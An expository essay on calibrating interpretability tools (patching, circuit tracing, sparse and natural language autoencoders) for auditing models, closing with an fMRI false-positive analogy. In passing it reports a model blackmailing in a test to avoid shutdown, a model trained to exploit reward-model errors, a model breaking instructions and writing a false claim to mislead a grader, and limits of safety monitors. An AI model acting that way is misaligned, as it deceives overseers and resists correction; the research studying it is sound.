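A score above 100% means the model on average prefers the wrong name. When the disconnected part is removed, the residual-stream direction keeps nearly all its effect, while the MLP direction loses most of it.

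Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who developed distributed alignment search, object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) that the test also rejects good explanations. In the tiny network, everyone agrees that *h*₃ is the genuine direction, but after removing its disconnected part, Wu and colleagues get an output of 1.8 instead of 5. Their calculation leaves the remaining direction shorter than the original. Restoring it to unit length, as Makelov and colleagues' patching formula requires, gives 5 for both the genuine and the illusory direction. With either calculation, the test cannot pick out the genuine direction in this simple network, although it did separate the two cases in GPT-2 Small.

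Wu and colleagues also interpret the 4.2% in the table as a failure to find anything, since they often get 85% in their own work. They say the other measure can mislead. If a model gives the right name a probability of 0.505 and a patch lowers this to 0.5025, the preference falls by half but no answer changes. Makelov and colleagues answer that several components often contribute to the same task, so one that shifts the preference by half is important even if it changes few answers by itself. Makelov and colleagues' tests on factual recall were weaker, because they searched for a separate direction for each pair of facts. Wu and colleagues reply that such a direction could fit that pair without being evidence about any other.

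Part of the dispute is over the word "illusion". Wu and colleagues reject it and call the effect a fact about how networks represent information. Their view is reasonable if the claim is that changing the direction can control the model, but it doesn't support the claim that the model uses the direction. Replacing the whole MLP, including that direction, had almost no effect on the answer, which is hard to reconcile with the MLP carrying the information in normal use.

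### Planting a wrong mechanism

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, investigated the dispute experimentally by planting hidden pathways in four pretrained models, the largest with seven billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt and became active only when an intervention pushed the model outside its usual range. Liu and Chen could switch the pathways off, so they could tell which interventions depended on them.

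On a task about choosing "he" or "she", distributed alignment search found the planted pathways whenever they were easy to use. For the three kinds of pathway that drive individual units outside their normal range, 81–100% of the search's successes got most of their effect from the planted pathway. When Liu and Chen barred the search from the directions the model really uses, it still had some successes, and in two of the four models nearly all of them were false. The search's success rate is therefore poor evidence of how a model works. Adding a penalty for unnatural activity cut the false share in GPT-2 from nearly all to under 5%, but only when the search could also reach the genuine directions.

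The results on unmodified models were more reassuring. When Liu and Chen patched whole activations, none of the successful patches relied on units outside their normal range, and at most 0.8% of those found by ordinary searches did. To check how far to trust this result, they ran the same test on the planted models. It caught 80–94% of the false successes when individual units left their normal range, but at most 2.6% when each unit stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, so real models could still contain pathways of that kind. But in unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, 49 of the barred search's 154 successes on subject-verb agreement depended on unusual activity.

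Developers have started to build warnings into their software. *reward-lens* (2026), a library for studying reward models, flags a patch if the new activation is far from natural ones by a standard statistical distance. It labels a flagged patch spurious if its effect is at least a tenth of the original difference, although a genuine patch should also have a large effect. Liu and Chen tested whether this distance can tell false successes from true ones. Its AUROC ranged from 0.28 to 0.82, where 0.5 is chance. Two other distances scored below 0.5 on the he-or-she task in every model, meaning that false successes tended to be closer to natural activations than true ones were.

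Activation patching is closest to being a trusted instrument when a researcher replaces a whole component, takes the replacements from similar prompts, and patches in both directions. The result then measures how much that component matters to the difference between those prompts. Patching a direction in activation space that was found by searching needs more evidence, such as a check that the effect survives when the part of the direction disconnected from the model's output is removed.

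### Circuit tracing and its replacement model

*Circuit Tracing*, Anthropic's 2025 paper on the method, uses cross-layer transcoders for its replacement model. A sparse autoencoder learns to reproduce an activation, whereas a transcoder learns to predict an MLP's output from its input through a few active features. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature can contribute to the output of later MLPs as well as the MLP in its own layer.

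The researcher then adapts this replacement model to one prompt. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains that the attention patterns and other nonlinear steps stay fixed at the values they took on that prompt, so everything that remains is linear. The strength of a link from one feature to another is then

link = (activity of the first feature) × (fixed weight between the two)

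Because the method fixes the attention patterns, the graph cannot explain why the model attended to one word and not another. The transcoders also imitate the MLPs imperfectly, so the method adds error nodes to supply whatever is missing. With these corrections, the adapted model always gives the original model's answer on that prompt, so a matching answer is not evidence that the graph is accurate.

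Researchers therefore measure the error in other ways, such as running the replacement model without the corrections and counting how often it predicts the same next word as the original. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers reported agreement about half the time. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), a circuit analysis of AI agents, reports 98.7% agreement for a small model with 0.6 billion parameters, but on prompts from its own tasks, so the two figures are not directly comparable. The paper found no circuit for one task in that model, and it uses the high figure to rule out poor imitation as the reason. That conclusion is too strong, because the replacement can predict the same word through a different computation, as it may do when adding numbers.

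Another approach is to score the graph. The replacement score is the share of influence that travels from the prompt to the answer through features, without passing through an error node. The completeness score is the share of each node's input that comes from features or words in the prompt, weighted by the node's importance. In November 2026, *Cross-Layer TopK* compared four transcoder designs on 100 prompts. The best scored 0.617 on replacement and 0.902 on completeness, so most of the input to individual nodes was explained, but more than a third of the influence on the answer passed through at least one error node. A per-layer design with the same number of active features scored 0.577 and 0.894.

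None of these figures is a success rate for explanations. The closest is in Anthropic's 2025 companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which reports that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts tried. The researchers made that judgement themselves and did not count how often a satisfying graph was wrong. Anthropic was similarly cautious when it released its software, writing in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) that the graphs "(partially) reveal" a model's steps.

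### Do the labels on features mean what they seem to?

A graph becomes an explanation only when someone labels its features, usually from the texts that activate them most. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), Purvi Goel and colleagues describe two features that both seemed to be about the word "green". When they asked Claude for the colour of grass, inhibiting one feature changed the answer to "Red", but inhibiting the other had no effect. The second feature turned out to concern the colour codes that programmers use, and inhibiting it changed the model's answer to a question about the code for green.

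Goel and colleagues then made ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, only one of which changed the answer when inhibited. They asked another model, Claude Opus 4.7, to rank the features in each group, and scored the rank it gave the right one:

score = (rank − 1) / (number of features − 1)

The score reflects how highly Opus ranked the right feature in a group, where 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Opus scored 0.457, barely better than chance, when it saw only the texts that activated each feature most strongly. Its score improved to 0.355 when it also saw the words each feature promotes and the later features it connects to. In a group of five, a score of 0.355 puts the right feature between second and third on average. There were few groups, and Anthropic asks readers to treat the results as preliminary, but the test bears directly on the usual practice of labelling features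 from their most strongly activating texts.

It also matters for audits. Goel and colleagues strengthened several features related to desperation in Claude Haiku 4.5, during a test where the model can use blackmail to avoid being shut down. Only one feature made the model blackmail. Judging by their connections, the others had to do with talking about desperation. An auditor who saw one of the other features active and reported that the model was desperate would have been misled by its label. The same doubt applies to the concealment features in Claude Mythos Preview's system card.

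The main safeguard is intervention, which means setting a feature to a chosen value and seeing whether the output changes as the graph predicts. The open library *circuit-tracer* lets anyone do this. However, Grant and colleagues note that some such experiments multiply a feature's value by up to 15, which may well push the model outside its natural range. If so, the check has the same weakness as patching.

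Predictions fixed in advance also help. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes a study by Michael Hanna and Emmanuel Ameisen of whether models plan their rhymes. The study sets two conditions that could fail. A feature must predict the rhyming word before the model writes it, and changing the feature must affect the word. Circuit tracing comes closest to being an instrument when it is used this way, to generate specific hypotheses about one prompt that someone then tests on the original model.

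### Do sparse autoencoders beat simple baselines?

A sparse autoencoder approximates an activation *x* as

*x* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …

where each *d* is a direction in the learned dictionary, each *f* is how active that feature is, and *b* is a constant. Training rewards an accurate sum with few active features. It doesn't reward finding the directions that the model's later layers use, so a dictionary may capture regularities in the text that have little to do with what the model has learned.

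In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025), Thomas Heap and colleagues ran a simple negative control by training autoencoders on networks whose weights were still random. Features from these networks got interpretability scores similar to those from trained networks. The score measures how well a language model's description of a feature predicts when the feature is active. A high score is therefore not evidence that a feature belongs to something the model learned, just as a band that also appears in knockout cells is not evidence that an antibody has detected its target. The fault may lie mainly with the score, but researchers have often used that score to argue that autoencoders work.

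A second control keeps the trained language model and makes part of the autoencoder random. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, the 2026 paper with the synthetic test described earlier, fixed either the feature directions or the pattern of activity at random values. These partly random autoencoders scored about as well as fully trained ones, with 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on predicting labelled properties from a few features, and 0.73 against 0.72 on changing the model's behaviour by editing features. Such scores are poor evidence that training found the right directions.

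SAEBench, released in 2025 by Adam Karvonen, Can Rager and colleagues, scored more than 200 autoencoders of eight designs on eight measures. Autoencoders that did better on the usual measures, such as reconstruction accuracy, did not reliably do better on practical tasks. One design was slightly worse on the usual measures but much better at keeping concepts separate.

AxBench, also from 2025, compares autoencoders with other methods for steering Gemma 2 models towards a concept and for detecting one. Wu, Geiger and other researchers who had defended distributed alignment search helped write it. Prompting worked best for steering. For detection, the difference between the average activations on texts with and without the concept did better than autoencoders, which were not competitive on either task. Dana Arad, Aaron Mueller and Yonatan Belinkov later showed that much of the steering gap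 came from choosing the wrong features. When they kept only features with a strong effect on the output, steering improved two- to threefold. This fits Anthropic's finding that one can learn little about what a feature does from the texts that activate it.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether sparse autoencoders help detect harmful intent in users' requests. Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect, even on kinds of request absent from their training data. Probes restricted to a few autoencoder features did distinctly worse on those new kinds. In March 2025 the team announced that it would give less priority to basic research on sparse autoencoders. The test covered only one task, and supervised probes have the advantage of labelled examples, but anyone who proposes an autoencoder as a monitor has to show that it outperforms a probe.

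The dictionary also depends on its training texts. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a refusal feature that was found with chat-formatted data but did not carry over to web text. Dictionary size matters too, as does the random seed. In a 2025 study by Patrick Leask and colleagues, about a third of the features in a larger autoencoder had no counterpart in a smaller one trained on the same data.

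### Autoencoders as a source of hypotheses

Most of these failures concern concepts that the researcher could already name. Kenny Peng, Rajiv Movva and colleagues argued in 2025 that autoencoders are better suited to discovering concepts nobody has thought to look for. A probe needs labelled examples, so researchers cannot use it to find out what to label. An autoencoder produces thousands of candidate features, and researchers can test the interesting ones by other means. If the test is independent of the autoencoder, a feature that later proves wrong or unstable wastes some time but does no lasting harm.

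Lee and colleagues describe some uses of this kind. Autoencoders have helped researchers find mislabelled examples in datasets. A project called Sieve promoted features for regular expressions, a notation for matching patterns in text, and improved a model's performance on coding examples that needed them. One researcher also got a lead from an autoencoder feature in the blind auditing game.

In 2026, sparse autoencoders have mainly been used in audits. Features for concealment and desperation gave Anthropic's researchers something specific to investigate, and Goel and colleagues write that their method helps them focus monitoring effort and resources. Across AuditBench as a whole, however, autoencoders added little. They can therefore provide useful leads in some cases, but they are a poor basis for concluding that a concept is absent.

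### Two attempts to grade the field

Lee and colleagues argue that interpretability could be used to evaluate models if its claims met three scientific standards. A claim should be falsifiable, meaning that a targeted test could prove it wrong. It should also be reproducible across runs and small changes, and predict what a model will do under new conditions. They rate four families of methods.

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
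|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models, which predict through concepts labelled by experts | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention maps | No | No | No |
| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

The paper gives no scoring procedure, so its ratings are matters of judgement. They also leave out activation patching and circuit tracing. The "no" for autoencoders on reproducibility agrees with the experiments on random seeds. The "yes" for probes is too generous, because outsiders had trouble reproducing the headline result of Apollo's deception probe.

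In another 2026 paper titled *Position*, this one about causal claims, Zezheng Lin and Fengming Liu examine the identification assumptions that interpretability papers leave unstated, meaning the conditions that must hold for a result to support a causal claim. For example, causal claims from patching depend on the patch not having activated a dormant pathway, and those from autoencoders depend on the dictionary dividing up concepts the way the model does. Lin and Liu say that researchers should number such assumptions, test at least one, and state how their conclusions would change if it failed.

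Lin and Liu's evidence comes from two small audits. In the first, one person coded ten papers that Lin and Liu had chosen deliberately rather than at random. None had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed some of them. Five treated a validation score as support for a causal claim without separating the two. In the second audit, two people coded 30 papers from their titles, abstracts and publication details. Lin and Liu again report that none had a dedicated section, but this count adds almost no evidence because an abstract could hardly show whether a paper has one.

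Between 19 and 26 of the 30 papers put a validation score in place of an assumption, depending on how Lin and Liu settled disagreements between coders. The coders agreed only weakly on whether a paper had disclosed its assumptions (a kappa of 0.26, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), so we can't tell from the audits how common the fault is. The argument for disclosure doesn't depend on the count, because Makelov's result and the autoencoder studies show that such assumptions can fail.

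Under the stricter rule, all six sparse autoencoder papers used a validation score in place of an assumption, but only two of the seven activation patching papers did. Lin and Liu attribute this difference partly to published work on illusions, which had made patching researchers more careful in their claims.

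## Can tools that describe activations in words be calibrated?

A sparse autoencoder's features mean little until someone labels them, and the labels can mislead. Activation oracles and natural language autoencoders (NLAs) skip that step by producing English sentences directly, but reading those sentences does not show how often they are true.

### Questions with known answers

An activation oracle answers questions about activations. To train one, researchers need questions they can already answer, so they use conversations in which an instruction determines the answer. In one training example, a user asks a chatbot to construct a logical paradox about quantum mechanics in its next response. The oracle must describe how the assistant engages the user, and the correct answer is that it presents such paradoxes. Some developers first train the oracle on a simpler task, reproducing up to 50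 of the tokens that came just before the activation.

The Anthropic paper *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) points out that this training works only where researchers can find out what an activation encodes. Auditors mostly want to ask about things that nobody wrote into the conversation, so they have to trust the oracle to generalize.

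The team's own oracles, built from Claude Opus 4.6, had two faults. Rewording a question moved their scores by about 10% in either direction, and they could invent content. One oracle, asked about a response on bypassing electronic locks, produced an unrelated story about a memorable brand name. The team finds such inventions harder to spot than an NLA's, because the question gives the oracle something to build a story around. The team used a minimal training recipe, which probably made both faults worse. Szablewski and colleagues found, using planted quirks, that oracles' success also depends heavily on how a behaviour got into a model.

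### From an activation to text and back

An NLA needs no questions or labelled answers. Anthropic published the method in May 2026, and Slava Chalnev independently developed a closely related one. An NLA uses two altered copies of the target model, the model under study.

1. Researchers run the target model on a text and record its activation at one position in one layer, often about two-thirds of the way through the network.
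2. The first copy, called the verbalizer, receives a fixed prompt asking for a description of a vector. The activation takes the place of the numbers that would normally encode one token of the prompt. The verbalizer writes four or five short passages.
3. The second copy, called the reconstructor, stops at the chosen layer. It receives only the passages, and a learned linear transformation turns its final activation into an estimate of the original one.
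4. The training program measures the squared distance between the estimate and the original, then adjusts both copies to make it smaller.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer needs reinforcement learning because the reconstruction error cannot be traced back through its choice of words. It writes several descriptions of the same activation, and those that lead to better reconstructions get higher rewards.

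Training starts badly if the verbalizer and reconstructor are plain copies of the target model, because the verbalizer writes nonsense when an activation replaces a word in its input. Claude Opus 4.5 therefore first summarizes text snippets, with instructions to focus on what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of each snippet. The verbalizer learns to produce these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor learns the reverse. During reinforcement learning, a penalty keeps the verbalizer close to the style it learned from the summaries.

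The usual score is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (mean squared error of the reconstructions) / (mean squared error of always guessing the average activation)

If always guessing the average gave an error of 0.50 and the NLA gave 0.15, the FVE would be 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.7. Anthropic's NLAs typically scored 0.3 to 0.4 after training on the summaries and 0.6 to 0.8 after reinforcement learning.

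### Why the score does not calibrate the text

Calibrating an NLA would mean comparing its text with independently known facts about what the activation represents. The FVE instead compares the original activation with one reconstructed from the text, so the text only has to carry enough information for the reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that nothing in the training objective requires the text to be readable or related in meaning to the activation. In some early runs without Claude's summaries, the text became garbled while the FVE rose.

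Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, distinguish picking out a state from describing it. They imagine an activation described as strong on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and as reflecting the model's decision to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the first part of that description. Deleting the second part, or replacing it with a false account of the activation's purpose, would change the score only as far as the edit changed the reconstructed vector.

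According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Chalnev's descriptions retrieved the right activation from among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. He took this mostly as confirmation that the round trip worked, not as evidence that the descriptions were good. Text can identify an activation without describing it, just as a shelf number identifies a library book. Simple linear probes classified the same activations better than his tool did.

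Defenders of NLAs can point to two experiments by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues. In the first, paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly, so the verbalizer and reconstructor had probably not developed a private code. In the second, deleting a true claim about the input text hurt reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to be used to check individual claims. False claims related to the text also helped reconstruction more than unrelated false claims. Šekrst and Geld argue that a score rewarding closeness to the right activation would produce this pattern, since true claims are on average the closest. Closeness seems to explain the results better than truth does, because a score that rewarded truth would give no credit to a false claim for being on the right subject.

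### Starting from false statements

In 2026, another research group tested how much an NLA's sentences depend on the summaries it starts from. They ran Anthropic's released code on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, and changed only the instructions to Claude.

In the mildest version, Claude added to every summary a sentence saying that Carthage must be destroyed, an opinion nobody would expect Qwen to hold. The verbalizer learned to repeat the sentence but dropped it within the first 12% of reinforcement learning, presumably because it used up space without helping reconstruction. When Claude instead expressed a love of Carthage throughout the summaries, that also almost disappeared. This is good evidence that training removes irrelevant opinions.

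The researchers then told Claude to make every statement false but related to the passage. When summarizing an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art, for example, Claude wrote that the craft came from 14th-century Portuguese fishing villages. The researchers trained one NLA on false summaries and a control NLA on ordinary ones. Claude Opus 4.8 then split the descriptions of 1,000 new texts into claims and checked each claim against the text.

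| | Ordinary summaries | False summaries |
|---|---|---|
| FVE before reinforcement learning | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims before | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The NLA that started from falsehoods nearly caught up in score, although 99.3% of its statements were implausible. "Implausible" here means wrong about the text, because nobody knows what Qwen computed.

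A few true fragments may account for most of the score. Even when told to write falsehoods, Claude almost always quoted the passage's last word correctly. An NLA that started from only the final paragraph of each summary, which deals with that word, reached an FVE of 0.67. Alternatively, the false statements may vary with the text in a regular way that the reconstructor learns to decode.

The experiment resembles Regnault's test of thermometers. The two NLAs differed only in the summaries used to start them, yet gave very different readings of the same activations. The FVE did not reveal the difference, so a high FVE does not guarantee that an NLA's sentences are true. Any truth in the sentences seems to come largely from Claude's summaries.

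This doesn't show that NLAs trained in the ordinary way are 99% wrong, because their training doesn't start from deliberate falsehoods. The control made about ten times as many plausible claims, but these were still only 7.6% of its total, down from 21% before reinforcement learning. The researchers used one small model and a fifth of the documents that Anthropic had used for it. Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6 did much better, with support for 64% of its claims about a text's theme, 28% of those about named people or things, and 24% of those about details. Its FVE was 0.61, lower than the control's. The models, texts and judges differed, but the comparison gives no reason to prefer the NLA with the higher FVE.

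### Anthropic's evidence

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their NLAs in five settings where they could predict what an activation should encode, such as a user's occupation when the context implies it. Results improved with training for all three Claude models, though sometimes only a little, as when the Opus 4.6 NLA rose from 83% to 86% on one classification test. A language model with access to the full text would probably do well on all five, so the team uses these tests only to compare NLAs with one another.

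The same paper reports that NLAs make false claims about the input at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly flat through training. Most of the false claims still fit the input's subject. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. Claims that recur at several neighbouring positions are more likely to be true, so the team relies on repeated themes and distrusts single details. These checks covered only claims about the input, and nobody knows whether claims about the model's reasoning follow the same pattern.

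The strongest support comes from the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. Early versions sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one conversation that ended in Russian, the NLA's descriptions referred to Russian well before the model wrote any, and even before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt. The team guessed that someone had translated training prompts into English but left the responses in the original language, and later found such data. This is strong corroboration because the data existed independently of the NLA's output.

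Another finding from the audit has weaker support. The team rigged a calculator tool to return 492 for a problem whose answer is 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 in advance and ignored the tool. Circuit tracing supported this interpretation, but its graphs also contain errors.

The team also tested descriptions by editing them. Just before the model wrote the second line of a couplet, the descriptions suggested a plan to rhyme with "rabbit". The team changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and made matching changes to related words. It ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activations. The model then ended the line as intended about half the time.

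In a similar test, a prompt offered the model a reward for even numbers although the user had asked for an odd one. Changing "rewarded" to "penalized" in the description made odd answers more common. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the description captured the model's belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld accept that the internal state affects the choice, but say it could equally represent the instructions or be a disposition towards one kind of answer. The setup was also fragile, and Anthropic could not reproduce it through its public service.

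These cases cannot supply an error rate, because they leave out the leads that came to nothing. The auditing benchmark comes closer to supplying one. In it, AI agents investigated the model from the blind auditing game, a model researchers had trained to exploit errors in reward models. Anthropic's announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), reports that without access to the training data, agents with an NLA found the hidden motive in 12–15% of runs, compared with less than 3% for agents with other tools.

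The gain is real, but the agents still failed in at least 85% of runs, and the model's flaw had been planted. The result also depended on the layer. An NLA for a later layer described particular odd behaviours but never the reward-model errors behind them. Anthropic had chosen the earlier layer because previous work had found a relevant feature there, a hint that an auditor of an unfamiliar model would not have.

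### A reading with nothing to check it against

Anthropic has also used NLAs to look for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, when the model doesn't say so. The team takes 50 random positions in a response, has the NLA describe each, and counts the response as aware if a grading model finds a reference to testing in any description. By this measure, Opus 4.6 was aware on 26% of problems in the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and in 16% of tests of whether it would take destructive actions while coding. The rate was below 1% in ordinary conversations.

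Nobody can observe what the model believed, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the measure changed as expected. It generally fell when they made test prompts more realistic, though some differences were within noise. It rose when they steered the model towards a representation of being tested and fell when they steered away. Šekrst and Geld object that a state encoding only the artificial style of a prompt would change in the same way. Steering does not settle this, because the steering direction came from comparing a prompt that announced a test with one that did not. The evidence does show that the NLA responds to some difference between tests and ordinary use.

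The percentages are much less reliable. Suppose that the NLA wrongly mentions testing at one position in 1,000 and that the errors are independent. With 50 positions, the rule would wrongly flag 1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 5% of responses. With 500 positions, it would flag about 39%. Two laboratories with the same NLA could therefore report very different levels of awareness by sampling different numbers of positions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their rule is arbitrary and their measure uncalibrated. In a simulated blackmail test, the measure showed less awareness than the model had openly written down. They recommend it only for comparisons between tests or conditions, which an uncalibrated measure can support if its readings rise with awareness.

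### Relying on the readings now

Anthropic has begun using tools that translate activations into text before they have been calibrated. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, announced on 3 December that the company's interpretability team had moved away from trying to explain networks completely, towards work likely to help safety within 6 to 18 months. Complete explanation had proved difficult, while translating activations into text was proving tractable. Anthropic now runs monitors based on these tools in production, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. In May the company had called NLAs too expensive for large-scale monitoring during training, so the monitors presumably read selected positions or use cheaper tools.

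One reason to hurry is that other evidence is getting worse. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warned that the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood.

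An uncalibrated reading can still serve as a lead, as it did with the Russian replies. But it would be a mistake to treat the absence of a warning as evidence of safety, because nobody knows what share of bad behaviour these monitors miss. Calling them a secondary defence avoids that mistake only if developers keep their other safeguards as strong as they would be without the monitors. As models write down less of their reasoning, there will be less independent evidence to check the descriptions against.

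### Which cases could calibrate them?

One NLA description can contain several kinds of claim, and each kind needs its own known cases.

| Claim in the description | Possible known case | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| What the text is about | The text itself | Themes often right, details mostly wrong |
| A word the model is hiding | A model that researchers trained to hide it | Word named at 14–27% of positions |
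| A word the model is about to write | Edit the description, steer, and see what the model writes | Worked about half the time for one couplet |
| Why the model behaves oddly | Faulty training data that someone later finds | A few cases, with no count of failures |
| That the model is aware of a test | None, only conditions that should raise or lower awareness | Moves in the expected direction |
| An unspoken intention nobody planted | None | None |

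The hidden words come from models that researchers trained to hint at a secret word, such as "moon", without ever saying it. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests twelve such models using verbalizers trained only on the models' original versions. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, instead verbalized the difference between each trained model's activations and the original's, and recovered the secret word for most of the models.

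A verbalizer could also succeed at this test by guessing from the model's hints, the risk Barez and colleagues warn about. In the early 1900s the psychologist Oskar Pfungst faced a similar problem with Clever Hans, a horse that appeared to do arithmetic. He showed that the horse failed when the questioner did not know the answer, because it had been picking up cues from the questioner's posture.

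As a comparable control, researchers could give a language model only the hinting text and count how often it guesses the word. The tool adds information only if it names the word more often than that model does. Researchers would also need the false-alarm rate, which they could measure by running the same verbalizer on the original model and counting how often "moon" appears.

These tests would calibrate an NLA for hidden words, but not for intentions. Psychologists could expose false self-reports because they had a separate record of what people had done. Petter Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces, and sometimes secretly swapped the photographs. Many people then gave reasons for a choice they had not made. Researchers have no such record of an AI model's intentions, unless they planted an objective themselves.

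Researchers could test some claims about intentions. During training, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro (a shortcut in code) against instructions, then added a line of code stating that it had used none. The NLA descriptions portrayed the line as a trick to mislead a grader. If that is right, the line should become rarer when the prompt makes clear that nobody will grade the code, and if it doesn't, the description is probably wrong. A drop would show that expecting a grader affected the behavior, but the model might have learned to add such lines whenever it expects grading, without any aim to mislead.

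## What goes wrong when a tool becomes routine before its failures are known?

Neuroscientists used brain-imaging software for about two decades before anyone thoroughly tested its common settings on real scans. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen to find which parts of the brain become more active during a task. Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2015), in *Can parametric statistical methods be trusted for fMRI based group studies?*, counted about 28,000 fMRI papers. They pointed out that developers had checked the statistics mainly on simulated data, although the noise from a living person in a scanner is very hard to simulate.

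### Finding brain activity that was not there

The software divides the brain into many thousands of cubes, called voxels, and tests each one for a change in activity. With so many tests, some voxels will look significant by chance, so researchers usually look for clusters. They keep the voxels that pass a first threshold, such as *p* = 0.01, and count a group of neighbouring voxels as a finding only if it exceeds a minimum size. The software sets that size so that the chance of even one false cluster anywhere in the brain should be 5%.

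Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson tested this with a negative control. They took public scans of healthy people resting in a scanner and analysed them as if the people had been doing a task. They drew two groups at random and used the software to test whether the groups' activity differed, so any difference it reported was false. They repeated this 1,000 times for each combination of settings in the three most common packages, SPM, FSL and AFNI. Their main paper, published in 2016, used scans of 499 people from Beijing, Cambridge and Oulu.

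With a first threshold of 0.01, the false-positive rate could reach 50% or more instead of 5%. At 0.001, the rate was much lower but still almost always above 5%. The default was 0.01 in FSL and 0.001 in SPM, while AFNI had no default. Many researchers also accepted any cluster of ten voxels at 0.001 as a rule of thumb. In the 2015 tests, most of the programs found at least one such cluster in 50–90% of the random comparisons.

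The formula for the minimum cluster size assumes that the similarity between voxels falls off with distance along a bell-shaped curve. In real scans it falls off more slowly, so chance produces larger clusters than the formula predicts. The formula also wrongly assumes that the signal is equally smooth all over the brain. These errors matter less with a strict first threshold, because the clusters that survive it are small. A permutation test avoids both assumptions by reshuffling people between the groups many times and recording the cluster sizes that result. It kept the false-positive rate at 5% in every comparison of two groups.

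### How many papers were affected?

Headlines in July 2016 announced that a software bug could invalidate 15 years of brain research, as Neuroskeptic (2016), in *False-Positive fMRI Hits The Mainstream*, recounts. The main fault was a pair of wrong assumptions, not a bug. But the 2016 paper had encouraged the alarm by implying that the problem affected all 40,000 fMRI papers. Thomas Nichols, one of its authors, wrote in the NISOx blog's *Errata for Cluster failure* (2016) that he regretted the number, and made a rough estimate of his own:

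40,000 × 0.80 × 0.59 × 0.79 × 0.24 ≈ 3,600

Nichols got his estimate by multiplying the shares of papers that had original data, corrected for multiple tests, used clusters to do so, and set the first threshold at 0.01 or looser. *Cluster failure revisited* (Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols, 2018) gave a second estimate of about 2,500 such papers out of 23,000. Nichols also estimated that about 13,000 papers had made no correction at all, which is probably worse. The journal at first declined to print a correction because it concerned interpretation rather than fact, but later agreed.

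Nobody can say which of these papers reported false findings. A large cluster with a *p*-value far below 0.05 would probably remain significant in a better analysis, while one just below 0.05 might not. Most authors had not archived their data, so others cannot redo the analysis.

Some developers thought the criticism was overdone. In *FMRI Clustering and False Positive Rates* (2017), AFNI's maintainers called the conclusions "unnecessarily alarmist" because they concentrated on the highest rates. Guillaume Flandin and Karl Friston, who helped to develop SPM, replied in *Analysis of family‐wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping* (2017) that the method fails only with a low first threshold and that this was already well known. They are right that the failure depends on the threshold. But even if specialists knew this, the many people who kept a default of 0.01 did not, which is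 a typical problem with black-boxing.

Other critics objected that the pretend tasks were unrealistic. Eklund and colleagues tested new designs, with two pretend tasks, longer rests, and an order that varied from person to person, and got essentially the same results. They also found that the permutation test, which they had recommended, also gave too many false positives when it was used to look for activity in a single group, especially with the Oulu scans. Many of these came from a large vein at the top of the brain whose signal happened to follow the pretend task. The rate came down to 5% only after they retrained a noise-removal program on the Oulu data and used two-sided tests. Simulations without this kind of noise would have missed the problem.

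### What changed, and what the defaults did

All three packages now offer permutation tests, which AFNI added after the criticism, but researchers' habits changed more slowly. *An Updated Survey on Statistical Thresholding and Sample Size of fMRI Studies* (Yeung, 2018) examined 388 studies, 270 of which used cluster-based inference. About 53% of these still used a threshold looser than 0.001 or did not report one, down from about 61% in an earlier survey. Most FSL users kept the default of 0.01, and only 23% used 0.001 or stricter, up from 20% in the earlier survey.

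Changing the default seems to have worked faster in GingerALE, a program that combines results from many brain-imaging studies. In 2016 its developers fixed errors that had inflated false positives and made a stricter method the default. *Trends in the sample size, statistics, and contributions to the BrainMap database* reports that this method became the most popular the same year. An influential paper recommended the method at about the same time, so the new default may not be the only reason for the switch.

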